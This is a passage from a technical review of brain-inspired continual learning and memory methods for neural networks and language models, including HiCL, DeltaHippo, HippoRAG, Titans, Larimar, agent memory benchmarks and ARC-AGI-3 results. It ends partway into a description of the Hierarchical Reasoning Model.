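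Elastic weight consolidation works well when the network is given the task each input belongs to, and barely improves on plain training when it is not. van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is because the method never compares classes from different tasks. For example, a network that learns to tell 0 from 1, and then learns to tell 2 from 3 while preserving the first ability, has had no practice at telling 1 from 2.

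### A model of the hippocampal circuit

*HiCL* (Kapoor, Mackey and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a network with parts named after regions of the hippocampus. An ordinary image network first extracts features, which pass through a layer of repeating waves loosely modelled on grid cells. A "dentate gyrus" layer keeps only the most active 5% of its 1,024 units, so that different tasks use mostly different units. A "CA3" stage refines this sparse pattern, and a "CA1" stage combines the original pattern with the refined one.

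HiCL has one copy of this circuit, called an expert, for each task. Each expert keeps a running average of its sparse patterns. When a new image arrives, the program sends it to the expert whose response is closest to that expert's average. HiCL also uses stored replay and elastic weight consolidation.

With 200 stored images per task, the larger version of HiCL scored 60.5% on class-incremental Split CIFAR-10. Plain stored replay scored 47.8%, and E2Net, another method that stores examples, scored 67.2%. HiCL did best on the harder Split Tiny ImageNet, with 25.5% against 15.4% for E2Net, but the upper bound was 60.2%. It also needed less than half as many calculations per image as E2Net, which saves computation but not data.

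In ablations of a HiCL version with 58.0% class-incremental accuracy, removing the routing by sparse patterns reduced accuracy to 18.4%, about the level of plain training. Removing the training step that pushes the experts' patterns apart had almost the same effect. Removing the CA3 stage raised accuracy slightly, to 58.7%, but that stage is a simple feedforward network rather than a memory that completes patterns, so this result is weak evidence about pattern completion. The ablations suggest that HiCL owes its performance more to sparse coding and separate experts than to copying the whole circuit.

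### An index instead of replay

*Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks* (Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from a theory that the hippocampus stores an index to memories elsewhere in the brain, not the memories themselves. Its method, DeltaHippo, records which input patterns each part of a network used for earlier tasks, then restricts later changes that would affect the response to those patterns.

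In the two-weight network, for example, the first task used the input (1, 1), so later changes must not alter the sum of the two weights. Learning that (1, 0) should give 0 pushes the first weight down. To keep the sum constant, the method raises the second weight by the same amount, and the network moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). It now gives the right answer for both inputs, without retraining on the first example.

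In a large network the patterns overlap, so DeltaHippo mostly slows changes instead of forbidding them. For each direction in the space of inputs, it allows this share of the normal change:

share = noise level ÷ (noise level + amount of past experience × strength of the direction)

If a direction was nine times as strong as the noise, the network can change along it at 1/10 of the normal rate after one task, and at 1/37 of the normal rate after four tasks of equal size. DeltaHippo applies the restriction twice because Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales the change to each weight separately. In the small example, Adam could turn a balanced change of −0.1 and +0.1 into −0.2 and +0.1, which would alter the sum.

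Another mechanism handles easily confused classes, such as a person's city of residence and city of death. When a new example is too close to the record of an earlier class, the program skips some updates and limits how much the new class can displace the earlier one.

Kim and Choi tested ten models with up to 8 billion parameters. These are the class-incremental results for the language model Llama-3.1-8B on two tests of recognising relations in text (TACRED and FewRel) and two of recognising what a user wants (Banking77 and CLINC150):

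| Method | TACRED | FewRel | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 37.6% | 47.5% | 29.8% | 65.2% |
| Most of the network frozen after the first task | 66.9% | 80.5% | 84.6% | 93.1% |
| DeltaHippo | 77.4% | 82.9% | 87.8% | 92.5% |

The advantage over freezing was largest on TACRED, which has many similar relations. On a smaller Llama model, DeltaHippo still recognised 76.6% of the examples from earlier relations that had a near-duplicate in a later task, compared with 63.0% for the best competing method.

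When the researchers rotated the same model's stored directions but kept their strengths, accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. This is good evidence that DeltaHippo depends on which directions it stores and does not work merely by making the network learn more slowly. A simplified version without any records of individual classes gained 32.0 percentage points over plain fine-tuning, compared with 36.5 for the full method. This version refines older engineering methods such as orthogonal weight modification, so it is hard to attribute most of the gain to ideas from the hippocampus.

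The comparison with replay is also weak. Kim and Choi tested stored replay only on smaller text models and image networks, and allowed it just one example per class, whereas van de Ven and colleagues had allowed 100. DeltaHippo is "without replay" in that it never returns to an earlier task's data, but it does reread the current task's data once training on it ends. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the index took up more than 11 gigabytes after TACRED, far more than the training sentences would. The method makes most sense where a system is not allowed to keep its old data.

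### Parts that learn at different speeds

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a trained language model to a patient with amnesia, because what it takes in from its input never reaches its weights. Inspired by brain rhythms, which run at different speeds, they designed a chain of network blocks that update at different intervals. If one block updates every 500 tokens and another every 10,000, the first updates 20 times for each update of the second. The fast block picks up new information quickly but soon loses it, while the slow one keeps what it learns for longer and can help restore what the fast one has lost.

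They added such blocks to Llama models and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The resulting models, called Hope, did better on three class-incremental text tests than both elastic weight consolidation and the same Llama models learning in context. The models learning in context had also received the extra 15 billion tokens, so the additional training data is unlikely to explain Hope's advantage over them.

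In another test, the models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers, from material in their input. Ordinary in-context learners lost most of the gains they had made on each language alone when they learned the two one after the other. A Hope model with three additional levels of memory almost matched the single-language results.

Behrouz and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on the same amount of text, a direct test of data efficiency. After 100 billion tokens, a Hope network with 1.3 billion parameters had a perplexity of 14.39 on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.92 for a transformer and 15.60 for Titans, an earlier design with a learned memory. But Hope differs from a transformer in several ways. In a separate ablation, replacing the multi-speed blocks raised average perplexity from 12.24 to 13.04, and removing several other components raised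 it more. Different update speeds seem to help, but they account for only part of the gain. Behrouz and colleagues do not regard forgetting as solved, because a network of limited size has to lose something to make room.

### Retraining on a small sample

In 2020 Prabhu, Torr and Dokania tested a deliberately simple program called GDumb. It fills a small memory with roughly equal numbers of examples from each class and ignores all other data. Before a test, it trains a new network only on the stored examples. It does nothing to prevent forgetting, yet it matched or beat many specialised methods in the settings those methods were designed for. Those methods trained on the whole stream of data, so they apparently gained little from the examples they did not keep.

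A survey by Mai and colleagues (2022) found that GDumb outperformed many newer methods on medium-sized datasets, but that a method which replays the examples most at risk of being forgotten did better on larger ones. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, iCaRL was the only data-storing method that clearly improved on plain replay, and only when the store was small.

GDumb needs a lot of computation because it has to train a new network whenever someone wants an up-to-date answer. In 2023 Prabhu and colleagues limited computation instead of storage, and found that replaying randomly chosen old examples beat every specialised technique they tried. Other researchers, such as Kim and Choi, don't allow stored data. This rule excludes GDumb from their comparisons, but it doesn't show that a new method learns more from the same examples. The main comparisons for HiCL, DeltaHippo and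 Hope do not include GDumb.

### What the tests leave out

Average final accuracy mostly measures forgetting. For data efficiency, it matters at least as much whether a network that has learned nine tasks needs fewer examples for the tenth. The usual tests don't measure this because they supply the full training set for every task. In the CIFAR-100 comparison, each network trained on a task's 5,000 images about 256 times.

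When the task is known, researchers can train a small separate network for each task as a baseline, so that nothing is forgotten and the trained layers share nothing between tasks. This baseline scored 76.8% on CIFAR-100, slightly more than stored replay or elastic weight consolidation. Brain-inspired replay scored 79.1%, so sharing knowledge between tasks may have helped it a little.

The data in these tests is also highly structured. According to *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization*, the standard versions give the network a signal during training when one task ends and the next begins, and most methods need this signal. DeltaHippo uses it to time updates to its index, and HiCL uses it to assign an expert. Learning without such boundaries has been studied less.

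Finally, old classes never return in these tests, whereas an animal keeps meeting most of the things it has learned about. These repeat encounters partly substitute for replay, so a method that looks essential on Split MNIST may matter less when old material recurs.

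## Experiments on language models with an added memory

DeltaHippo and Hope protect what a language model stores in its weights. Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model a separate memory to consult, much as the theory of complementary learning systems pairs a fast hippocampus with a slow neocortex. Developers already do something similar with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. In plain RAG, a program splits documents into passages and uses a network to convert each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It then finds the passages whose embeddings are most similar to that of the user's question and adds them to the model's input. RAG wasn't based on the hippocampus, so to show that the brain-inspired design helps, a memory has to outperform plain RAG as well as a model without a memory.

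### Latent learning and the reversal failure

A language model trained on the sentence "X is Y's son" often cannot answer the question "Who is X's parent?", yet it answers easily when the sentence is in its input. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one case of a wider problem with latent learning, which means picking up information that the present task doesn't require but a later one might. Tolman and Honzik's rats did this when they learned the layout of a maze before it held any food.

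Gradient descent does little to make a network learn this way. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" adjusts the weights to make "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught", but does nothing to make "Plato" more likely after "Who taught Aristotle?"

Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on four tasks. In each, the training data contained some information that the training itself never required the network to use:

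- **Reversals:** The network learned 20,000 facts relating 1,000 invented entities, such as "X contains Y". It also saw the reverse of all but 200 of them, and the test asked for those 200.
- **Codebooks:** The network saw the full definitions of 4,096 codes. For some codes, certain symbols never appeared in an encoded message during training, and the test used only those symbols.
- **Semantic structure:** The network read documents about 1,100 entities, then answered questions that required reversals or two-step inferences.
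- **Mazes:** An agent practised walking to 15 of the 20 objects in a maze. The test sent it to the other five, which it had often passed.

The ordinary networks could recall the original facts and the code definitions. They could also reverse a fact or apply a code when the relevant text was in their input. Without that text, they scored close to zero on the hidden reversals and codes.

In the retrieval condition, the researchers added earlier training examples to the input, at least one of them relevant, during both training and testing. Networks given these examples did very well on the reversals and codes. In the mazes, they reached the untrained objects more often than the ordinary agents did, but much less often than they reached the trained objects. The gain on semantic structure was small.

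The researchers used oracle retrieval, which always found a relevant memory by design. In one version of the maze task, every retrieved walk came from the right maze, included the target object and began at or near the agent's position. A real memory system has to find such an example among thousands, so these scores measure the benefit of perfect retrieval, not of an actual memory system.

The networks also had to learn how to use what they retrieved. When the researchers removed the training documents that stated a fact together with its reverse, the networks scored only about 12% on the hidden reversals, even with the oracle. The benefit came from the content of the memories, since neither retrieving irrelevant examples nor training on larger batches helped.

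This experiment is directly relevant to data efficiency because both kinds of network learned from the same documents and made the same number of training predictions. The memory let the network answer questions that would otherwise have needed more training examples. But the experiment supports retrieval in general, and Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their point partly repeats what was already known, that RAG is useful.

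Changes to training can also reduce the reversal failure. One is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the network to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* that this works only if the training makes the network predict the entity that answers the reversed question. Their analysis suggests that the network then stores the two directions as separate entries. This training therefore seems to teach the network a second fact, whereas retrieval lets it work out the reverse when it is asked.

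### Retrieval through a graph of facts

Plain retrieval judges each passage separately, which causes trouble when an answer depends on two of them. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, addressed this with the theory behind DeltaHippo, that the hippocampus holds an index to memories. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads each passage and extracts facts in three parts, such as (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello).
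2. The program joins the facts into a graph, in which names and phrases are points and relations are links. It also links phrases with very similar embeddings, since they may be synonyms.
3. When a question arrives, the language model picks out the names in it, and the program finds the closest matching points in the graph.
4. Activation spreads from those points along the links.
5. Each passage's score is the total activation of the phrases it contains, and the highest-scoring passages go into the model's input.

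The fourth step uses Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that models a walker who starts at the question's terms and follows links at random, but at each step has a 50% chance of jumping back to the start. A point's activation is the share of time the walker spends there.

One example is the question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" One passage states that Hort was born in Montebello, and another that Montebello is in Rockland County. The graph is a chain from Hort to Montebello to Rockland County. The walker spends 58% of the time at Hort, 33% at Montebello and 8% at Rockland County. The first passage mentions Hort and Montebello, so it scores 0.92. The second mentions Montebello and the county and scores 0.42, although it doesn't contain Hort's name. A passage about Horton Park, which has no link to Hort, scores 0. When the researchers later ran this question through a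 strong plain retriever, it ranked Horton Park second and missed the Montebello passage.

HippoRAG's first tests used three sets of 1,000 questions that require more than one passage. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its top five passages included 89.1% of those needed, compared with 68.2% for the best plain retriever. HippoRAG gained only 2.7 percentage points on MuSiQue and did slightly worse on HotpotQA. Without the spreading, its average over the three sets fell from 72.9% to 56.2%.

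A newer plain retriever, NV-Embed-v2, then overtook HippoRAG on average. In response, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, introduced HippoRAG 2. It adds whole passages to the graph as points of their own, so that their context isn't lost. It also compares the whole question with the stored facts, not just the names in it, and a language model discards irrelevant facts before activation spreads. The table gives F1 scores, which measure how far an answer's words overlap with the correct ones. The same language model wrote all the answers:

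| Memory | NaturalQuestions | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 26.1 | 42.8 | 47.3 | 38.4 |
| Plain retrieval (NV-Embed-v2) | 61.9 | 45.7 | 61.5 | 75.3 | 57.0 |
| HippoRAG | 55.3 | 35.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 | 53.1 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 63.3 | 48.6 | 71.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 |

Plain retrieval raised the average by 18.6 points, and HippoRAG 2 added another 2.8. More than half of that extra gain, summed over the seven sets, comes from 2Wiki, whose questions centre on named entities and so suit a graph of names. The graph clearly helps to connect facts. The general idea of an index came from the hippocampus, but the algorithm that spreads activation through the graph came from web search.

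These tests measure recall. Every system had access to all the passages, and the researchers did not vary how many it received. HippoRAG also cost 10 to 30 times less per question than a method that alternates between searching and reasoning, but the saving was in computation rather than data.

### Splitting text at surprising points

People remember continuous experience as separate events, and often perceive a new event when something unexpected happens. Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, used this idea to help language models handle texts longer than their usual input. Their system, EM-LLM, measures how surprising each token is:

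surprise = −log(probability the model gave to the token)

The program begins a new event when a token's surprise exceeds the recent average by more than a set multiple of the standard deviation. If recent tokens had an average surprise of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the multiple is 1, the threshold is 3. A token that the model gave a probability of 10% has a surprise of 2.3 and stays in the current event, while a token given 1% has a surprise of 4.6 and starts a new one. The program then adjusts the boundaries so that tokens within an event resemble each other more than they resemble tokens outside it.

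As the language model in EM-LLM writes, each of its layers retrieves the stored events most similar to what it is processing. It can also retrieve the events just before and after those, in imitation of people, who tend to recall an item's neighbours after recalling the item. The model needs no further training.

The best test of the surprise rule is a comparison with InfLLM, which also retrieves blocks of earlier tokens but cuts the text into fixed-size blocks. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, EM-LLM's best version improved the average score for all five language models tested, but only by 0.2 to 1.8 points. With Llama 3, the average score on a second collection fell. The rule helped more in some tasks that require finding one specific passage, and on one of these, Mistral's score rose from 64 to 84.

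EM-LLM's lead over plain retrieval was much larger, at 30.5% on LongBench with Llama 3.1. Fountas and colleagues attribute this mainly to retrieving separately in each layer. InfLLM also retrieves inside the network, so splitting text at surprising points probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. EM-LLM also found a password hidden in a text of 10 million tokens, which shows excellent recall but not how many examples it needs to learn something.

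### How transformers already resemble human memory

Transformers without an added memory already resemble human memory in some ways. When people recall a list of words, they tend to follow each word with one that was near it in the list, more often the next word than the previous one. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An et al., 2024) reports a similar pattern in the attention of ordinary language models. Some attention heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. These heads contribute to in-context learning, and their attention pattern resembles a standard psychological model of human recall.

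The two behave similarly, in addition to the mathematical match between attention and recall in a Hopfield network. This doesn't show that the brain and the transformer use the same mechanism, because an attention head that predicts text by finding what followed the same word earlier will favour the following word whether or not it works like a hippocampus.

People and networks also seem to face similar trade-offs between fast and slow learning. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compared learning in context with learning by changing the weights. Learning in context worked better when related examples were grouped, and learning in the weights worked better when they were mixed. People likewise learn better from grouped examples when a task has a simple rule, and from mixed examples when they have to learn it gradually.

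Fast learning from examples in the input can also reduce lasting learning in the weights. A network that solves a task from those examples makes few errors, so gradient descent changes its weights little, and they retain little of the task. An added memory could avoid this problem by storing the examples, but a language model that already learns well in context may gain little else from it.

### Writing a fact in one step

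*Larimar* (Das, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2024) is explicitly based on complementary learning systems. A language model is the slow learner, and a table of 512 rows is the fast memory. To store a sentence, the program uses an encoder to convert it into a list of numbers, then computes the table contents that best fit everything stored so far. It does this in one calculation, without gradient descent. When the model answers a question, the content retrieved from the table influences each word of the answer.

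A table with one row and one number shows how writing works. Suppose it holds 4, and the program writes 6 to the same place. The best fit to both is their average:

new content = 4 + (6 − 4) ÷ 2 = 5

The program forgets the first number by reversing its contribution, which leaves 6. Larimar can therefore delete a single fact without retraining, as long as the program can recompute where it wrote that fact.

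Das and colleagues tested whether Larimar could replace a fact that the language model already knew with an invented one. They checked whether the model preferred the new answer, whether it still did so when they rephrased the question, and whether it left related facts alone. Larimar built on the model GPT-J did about as well as ROME, a method that edits the weights, except on rephrased questions:

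| Method | Same wording | Rephrased | Related facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| New fact placed in the input | 99.7% | 91.0% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| Larimar | 99.6% | 88.4% | 80.4% |
| Larimar with two rephrasings stored | 99.8% | 93.6% | 79.2% |

The second row matters most for data efficiency, because putting the new fact in the input also takes one exposure. This worked slightly better on rephrased questions than Larimar with a single stored sentence. Larimar's advantage was that the new fact rarely changed answers about related facts. Larimar also uses a separate detector to decide whether a question concerns a stored fact, so the table does not isolate the effect of the memory.

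Larimar was about eight times as fast as ROME. It recalled nearly all of 512 stored facts, but only 82% when the researchers wrote 1,024 into the same 512 rows. In another test, the smaller version of Larimar recalled 86% of 256 recent facts, compared with 42% for Mistral, a larger model given the facts in its input. With only 64 facts, Mistral recalled 98% and Larimar 89%. The memory helped when there were more facts than language models of the time could handle in their input, but today's models accept much longer inputs.

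### A memory that changes during use

HippoRAG and EM-LLM store pieces of text or the network's response to them. The memory in Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni's *Titans* (2025) is a small neural network whose weights change as the model reads. Ordinary attention handles the most recent text, and the memory network retains information from earlier text. A third part holds general knowledge about the task and stays fixed during use.

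The network learns to link keys to values, and it changes most when its prediction is most wrong. Behrouz and colleagues took this from the observation that people remember surprising events better. They measure surprise by the gradient, the same quantity that ordinary training uses:

change = η × previous change − θ × gradient

new memory = (1 − α) × old memory + change

θ sets how strongly the present token affects the memory, η sets how long an earlier surprise continues to have an effect, and α sets how fast the memory fades. Suppose a surprising token changes one weight by 0.5, and the next token is fully expected, so its gradient is 0. If η is 0.5, that token still changes the weight by 0.25. The memory therefore records what follows a surprise as well as the surprise itself.

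Behrouz and colleagues note that these formulas are equivalent to gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, two standard techniques in deep learning. Applying them while the model is in use is new. They report that Titans outperformed transformers limited to the same input length, roughly matched transformers that could attend to the whole text, and found single facts in texts of more than two million tokens.

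In the later comparison with Hope, Titans also predicted Wikipedia text better than a transformer trained on the same amount of text. This is a more direct measure of data efficiency, but the two designs differ in several ways, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the surprise rule.

*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear, which made its results hard to reproduce.

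What the memory learns is also temporary, whereas a person who learns a skill from a few examples can still use it the following week. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes a related design, notes that skills typically do not carry over to a new text once the memory is cleared, and uses the term "test time memorization" instead of "test time training".

### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

Webb, Mondal and Momennejad (2025), in *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, based their design on the prefrontal cortex, parts of which neuroscientists associate with different steps in planning. They divided the work among several copies of one language model, each with its own instructions. One copy breaks the task into smaller goals, another proposes actions, and a third sends back any action that breaks a rule. Others predict what each action would lead to, estimate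 how good the result would be, and detect when a goal has been reached. The program searches through several possible sequences of actions before it acts.

The system was tested with GPT-4 on finding routes through graphs and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The system solved about three quarters of the three-disc puzzles, compared with about one in ten for GPT-4 alone. It also did better than GPT-4 when GPT-4 was given worked examples or told to reason step by step.

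The planner makes many more calls to the language model than GPT-4 alone does, so part of the improvement comes from extra computation. Proposing moves, checking them and searching ahead are old techniques in AI, and the program would work the same way without the names of the brain regions. The results are good evidence that dividing up the work improved GPT-4's planning, but the program doesn't change the model's weights or store new experience, so they don't measure learning. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models plan much better without such help.

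### Comparisons with plain retrieval and long inputs

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a language model needs a separate memory even if its input can hold its whole history, because a long input doesn't persist between sessions, takes a lot of computation to process, and gives no control over what to delete. Two experiments from 2026 directly compared long inputs with separate memories.

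Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness the Memory*, tested eleven kinds of memory with the same language models and histories. Their systems do not include HippoRAG 2, but one of them also builds a graph of names and relations. Another groups a conversation into episodes before choosing what to reread, although they tested only an approximation of the original method. These are some of the scores with the model Qwen3-32B:

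| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | Test-time learning | Seconds per LoCoMo question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 58% | 55% | 81% | 2.6 |
| Graph of names and relations | 68% | 63% | 63% | 29.2 |
| Short summaries leading to full pages | 59% | 56% | 85% | 6.5 |
| Episodes | 27% | 11% | 81% | 4.2 |
| Whole history in the input | 67% | 19% | 76% | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the history | 40% | 29% | 25% | 4.7 |

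LoCoMo and LongMemEval test recall of facts from long conversations, and the graph did best on both. Test-time learning, in which the system has to learn a task from its history, is a closer test of data efficiency. On this test, the graph did much worse than plain retrieval, and the episodes did only as well as plain retrieval. Fine-tuning did worst, which fits the theory that small weight changes are a poor way to learn from a few experiences.

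The best memory also depended on the task. Retrieving more entries improved answers to questions but worsened an agent's decisions when it had to carry out a series of actions. Huang and colleagues found that the retrieved text drew the model's attention away from its present situation. For simulated household tasks, memories that condensed past experience into general strategies did better.

*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a deliberately simple memory called BRIDGE. It keeps the original text with short notes, finds relevant parts by matching both words and embeddings, and presents them in chronological order. On one standard test it came within 1.4 points of the best published memory system, which is within the margin of error. On another it beat the best earlier memory system by about six points. When the language model Gemini 3 Flash could read the entire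 history of about a million tokens, it scored 7.1 points higher than BRIDGE and 13 to 20 points higher than the published memory systems. Rereading everything can therefore still give the best answers with a strong model, but it used at least 17 times as much input as BRIDGE.

Liu and colleagues argue that these tests measure only whether a system can find a memory, so they designed others that require using it. In one, an assistant sees a coding convention or a procedure in four to six earlier sessions, without being told the rule, and then has to follow the pattern in a new case. Of all the tests in these two studies, this one comes closest to learning a skill from a few examples. BRIDGE, a simple memory not particularly modeled on the brain, did best. It beat systems that reduce conversations to short facts, because such facts lose the form of the examples.

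However, LangMem, which stores separate facts, applied a rule more often than BRIDGE when someone had mentioned the rule once in passing. One such rule was that every public part of a website must limit how often people can use it. BRIDGE had retrieved the rule in all 20 cases the researchers checked, but the language model often failed to act on it. Displaying the rule more prominently in the input closed most of the gap, without any change to what BRIDGE stored or retrieved.

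## Results on public benchmarks

Liu and colleagues built BRIDGE and also designed some of the tests on which it did best. In an open benchmark, outsiders set the test and anyone can enter any method, so a brain-inspired system has to compete with methods its inventors might not have chosen for comparison. However, entries differ in many ways at once, including how much they learned beforehand, so a ranking shows which methods work well but seldom why.

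### Learning an unfamiliar game

In 2019 François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and published a set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules. The best models now solve 98.5% of the first set and 95.8% of the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

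*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has a few controls, but no instructions and no stated goal. It has to act to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels require it to combine what it learned in earlier ones. Random play sometimes solves an opening level, but the designers required that a million random moves solve none of the later ones, so rewards are sparse.

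The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level scores 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The maximum score for a level is 115%. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last counts five times as much as the first. Computation between actions doesn't affect the score, so it reflects data efficiency.

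The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, explains that the organisers originally used the second-best player's number, but changed it after finding that one lucky run could set the standard. At least two people solved each game, but many players failed. In one public game, 12 of the 14 people who tried it failed, while all ten players solved another. Matching the baseline therefore means matching a typical successful player, which is harder than matching a typical person.

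When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% with the standard setup, and 99.9% with a setup that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. In the second setup, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Other models have since come close or gone further. The table combines that report with ARC Prize's list and figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

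| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't show which setup produced Fable's 97.7%, but the figure is so far above the model's standard score that it almost certainly belongs in the last column.

These results are strong evidence that large pretrained networks can learn a new task from little experience. ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented. But the count of actions leaves out the model's training on text. Astra learns new games quickly because of this long prior training, as do the networks in Harlow's task.

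A model that does well on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 can still do badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solves 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2 but scores only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, though differences in setup may account for part of that gap.

ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are limited by their narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, and that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Real environments are messier and more open-ended, and the organisers don't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. They are also concerned about practice on similar games, and their paper on the benchmark describes how a developer could generate millions of ARC-like puzzles and train on the solutions. They suspect that something like this happened with the earlier sets, because Google's Gemini 3 used the usual ARC colour code although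 it hadn't been given the code. Such practice is harder for ARC-AGI-3 because its test games are hidden and differ from the public ones, but developers had known the format for months before GPT-6 appeared.

### What a model remembers between moves

The gap between the two setups comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls how much of its own history the model can see. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and carries forward only the notes it writes.

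OpenAI had noticed this problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and replaced the dropped history with a summary, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.

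This kind of memory helped GPT-6 Astra more than extra thinking did. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% in a harness that preserved its state, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. Differences in memory also account for much of the apparent gap in a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison mixed the two setups.

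Outsiders cannot see the state that OpenAI's setup preserves, so it is hard to say what kind of memory helped. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of memory that anyone can inspect. Their harness records every screen, action and result in a log, which the model searches by writing code. For example, the model can look up every moment when its score changed, or replay old moves through its own simulation of the game to check a suspected rule. The comparison agent had the same tools and could write notes freely, but had no automatic log.

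The log raised scores on the public games by 18 percentage points on average. Extra tools for taking notes added little. A model that writes notes has to guess what will matter later, and it can leave out details that a complete log would keep. Latent learning poses the same problem. In NetHack, a long dungeon game in which death is permanent, an agent that kept the log from one attempt to the next scored up to 2.2 times as high as the agent without it.

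The experiment is good evidence that a store of single experiences reduces the number of interactions needed, since the model and tools stayed the same. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of game, because the researchers used the public set, which is easier than the hidden one. Performance can vary widely. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another when it used an earlier harness from the same university, Duke.

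The theory of complementary learning systems would predict that a slow learner benefits from an episodic memory such as this log. The log provides that benefit without the mechanisms a brain uses to get it, since it doesn't separate similar patterns, complete damaged ones or replay anything to train the network. Fox and colleagues justify the log by its simplicity and by how well language models now write code.

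### The open competition

ARC Prize also runs a yearly contest with prize money for teams that publish their programs. Entries must run on limited hardware without internet access, which excludes the largest commercial models and gives unusual ideas a better chance than they have in the main ranking.

Midway through the 2026 contest, ARC Prize (2026) gave awards to the three leading programs for ARC-AGI-3. All three are agents built around freely available language models, and ARC Prize doesn't present any of them as modelled on the brain. The first, by Tufa Labs, wrote and ran Python code and discarded its oldest messages when its input filled up. Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made its model play worse. The other two programs took pictures of the board as input and kept running reflections on what they had tried.

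Tufa Labs also won the final ARC-AGI-3 contest in December, with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, where the previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to adaptation during the test. PRO-LONG, which won first place in the paper contest, uses a log that is similar in function to episodic memory. None of the other winners described here is closer to the hippocampus.

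Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another highly ranked agent, which tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions. It records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, and it never trains its weights on the test games. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices in design and training, with no single decisive component.

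### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a brain-inspired system that attracted wide attention for its results on these benchmarks. Its design is based on the observation that activity changes more slowly in higher areas of the cortex than in lower ones. The network has a fast and a slow recurrent module. The fast module works on details for several steps, then the slow module updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point.

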